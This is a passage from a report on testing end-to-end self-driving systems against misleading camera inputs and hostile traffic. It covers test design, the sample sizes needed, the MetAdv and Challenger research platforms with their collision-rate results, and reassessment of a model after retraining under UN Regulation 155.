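China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Its technical requirements cover external connections, communications, software updates and data, but include no dedicated test for misled cameras. China is also preparing a national rule on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN working party that the rule builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions. These provisions may include tests that the UN rules lack.

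### A sound test programme

Because the rules leave so much open, the quality of the manufacturer's own tests matters a lot. Good testers start from dangerous behaviour, such as failing to yield or stopping in a live lane, and then choose scenarios in which it could occur. Each dangerous scenario needs a harmless counterpart. For example, a test with a pedestrian on a crossing should be paired with one in which the crossing is empty. Otherwise, a car that stops at every crossing would get a perfect result.

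Every disturbed run needs an undisturbed run in the same scenario for comparison. A third run, with a disturbance of similar strength that is not designed to mislead the system, such as random noise, helps separate the effect of an attack from the effect of a poor image. If the car fails equally often with random noise, the system has a general robustness problem that a defence against attackers alone would not solve.

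Single runs can't support firm conclusions, because even identical simulations can end differently. A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs needed for each condition:

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the crash rate without the disturbance and $p_2$ the rate with it. With this many runs, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. About 12 runs per condition are enough if the disturbance raises the crash rate from 5% to 50%, but about 140 are needed if it raises the rate from 5% to 15%. The formula assumes independent runs, so 140 runs on one street would be much weaker evidence than 140 runs on different streets.

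The results should list crashes, impact speeds, traffic violations, needless stops and unfinished routes separately, because a combined driving score can rank a stationary car below one that hits people. For systems that can fail to produce a path, the results should also list those failures. They should state how often each safeguard activated, since a car that needed its emergency brake 40 times to avoid crashing came closer to crashing than one whose model drove correctly.

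Developers can test first on recordings, which are cheap, then in closed-loop simulation, and finally in a real car on a closed course. Results on recordings predict failures on the road only moderately well, so testers should not discard every disturbance that looks harmless in them. Testing a random sample of these disturbances in simulation would show how many dangerous ones the tests on recordings miss. In the car, testers can blend virtual pedestrians into the real camera images.

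Testers should test the complete car with its safeguards on and, where this is safe, again with them off. The first result shows what would happen on the road, and comparing it with the second shows how much depends on the safeguards. An independent team should supply some of the disturbances and keep them secret from the developers until the test. The team should know how the defences work so that it can adapt its attacks to them.

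The developer should set the pass criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss a failed scenario as unrealistic. Sometimes a scenario is unrealistic, and a written reason for each exclusion allows an assessor to challenge the decision.

### MetAdv and tests with hostile traffic

Some research platforms support parts of such a programme. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that connects the CARLA simulator to physical hardware and vehicles, so testers can move from software alone to a complete car. It supports UniAD, VAD and language-based models, and the researchers list compatible cars from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng, among others. The platform can disturb images, change objects in the scene and create dangerous traffic situations.

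MetAdv can also record the driver's eye movements and brain activity in a simulated cockpit, and every time the driver takes over in a real car. Liu and colleagues propose measuring robustness by comparing how often drivers take over. This is useful for supervised cars, but a low number may mean either that the system drove well or that the driver failed to notice a problem. Testers would need to check each drive for moments when the driver should have taken over.

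The paper is a short demonstration without test results. It shows that one platform can combine these kinds of tests, but it does not show how well the platform's simulated attacks predict what happens in a real car.

Other platforms test driving systems with hostile traffic, in which another vehicle cuts in, brakes suddenly or blocks the lane. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these tests from those that disturb perception, whether through an attack or through natural causes such as bad weather. In hostile traffic, the situation is difficult but the camera images are accurate. A system can therefore fail the test with perfect perception, and passing it is no evidence that the system would cope with a manipulated image.

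*Challenger*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, describes a case in which the cameras showed another vehicle correctly but UniAD predicted its movement incorrectly. The vehicle was to the right of UniAD's car and was trying to overtake. UniAD predicted that it would turn right and did not give way. The researchers suspect that vehicles in the right-hand lane usually turned right in the training data.

Xu and colleagues generated 156 scenes with hostile traffic and tested four end-to-end models on them. They also regenerated the images of the ordinary scenes to check how much of any change in the results came from the artificial images. The table shows how often a planned path led to a collision within three seconds, averaged over three time horizons.

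| Model | Ordinary traffic, real images | Ordinary traffic, generated images | Hostile traffic, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The middle column is the fairer baseline because it differs from the last column only in the traffic. The paper nevertheless calculates its headline increases from the real images. VAD's collision rate in hostile traffic is about 27 times as high as in ordinary traffic with real images, and 19 times as high as in ordinary traffic with generated images. The increase is large either way, but a test needs a baseline with the same kind of images.

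Xu and colleagues discarded any scene in which the car could not have stayed safe by following its original recorded path, but their tests were open-loop. Geng and colleagues ran their hostile-traffic tests in a closed loop but published no such check. A better test would combine a closed loop with a check that a safe path exists.

Xu and colleagues call their open-loop test conservative, but this is doubtful, because such tests can understate the danger as well as overstate it.

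Hostile scenes that made one model fail often made others fail too. When Xu and colleagues kept only the scenes in which one model failed, each of the other models failed in 45% to 85% of them. A single collision in a scene counted as a failure, and the comparison doesn't include how often each model failed across all 156 scenes. Some of the overlap may therefore come from scenes that were hard for every model, rather than from a shared weakness.

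Geng and colleagues adapted the hostile vehicle to each model's own driving, so UniAD and VAD faced different traffic. This works well for finding a model's weaknesses but makes it hard to rank the two models. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Xu and colleagues needed about 14 minutes per scene on a server with four graphics processors, or roughly a day and a half for the whole set of scenes.

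### Reassessment after an update

An assessment applies to one version of a system, on certain roads and with certain people responsible for supervising it. In a modular car, an engineer can often change the braking logic without affecting sign recognition, but retraining an end-to-end model can alter every part of its driving, including behaviour the developer did not mean to change. A retrained model still needs driving tests even if it does better on recordings, as the retrained versions of openpilot showed.

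After retraining, the developer should first repeat a fixed set of tests and compare the results scenario by scenario, because the total number of failures can stay the same while the weaknesses change. Suppose the old and new versions both fail 10 out of 200 scenarios. If they fail the same 10, little has changed. If the new version passes eight of those but fails eight others, it has eight new weaknesses.

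A fixed set of tests is not enough, because developers gradually adapt their systems to it. Testers also have to search for weaknesses specific to the new version. An attack that no longer works after an update may have failed only because the attacker prepared it for the old model. The assessment should therefore test whether an attacker who put the same effort into the new version would succeed.

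Under Regulation 155, manufacturers must notify the approval authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance with respect to cybersecurity. The authority can then accept the modification or require a further assessment. Manufacturers may disagree about whether retraining a driving model counts as such a modification. A company could describe it as an ordinary improvement in driving, even though it may have made the model easier to mislead. It would be safer to treat all retraining as covered by the rule until tests show otherwise.

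UN experts are still working out how the rules for software updates and automated driving fit together. In 2026, a task force reviewed the cybersecurity and software requirements in the driving rules and discussed wider use of an identification number for approved software, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a number would help investigators identify which version a car was running when it crashed, but they could not tell from it how that version behaves under attack.

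The risk sometimes has to be reassessed even when the software has not changed, because a newly published attack can raise the feasibility rating. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and report the results at least once a year. They also have to make it possible to analyse attempted attacks afterwards. For attacks that mislead a camera, that should mean keeping the images from before a crash or a sudden stop.

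Releasing an update to a small part of the fleet first limits the damage if the tests missed a problem. But a few weeks without incidents on a few hundred cars can rule out only common problems, and an attacker may wait until the whole fleet has the new version. So the manufacturer also needs a quick way to return to the previous version or restrict where the cars drive.

New operating conditions can affect the risk as much as new software. A robotaxi that starts to use motorways needs more room to stop, and a car that moves to another country meets unfamiliar signs. Removing the supervising driver changes the assessment even if the model stays the same, because every error the driver used to correct now needs another safeguard.
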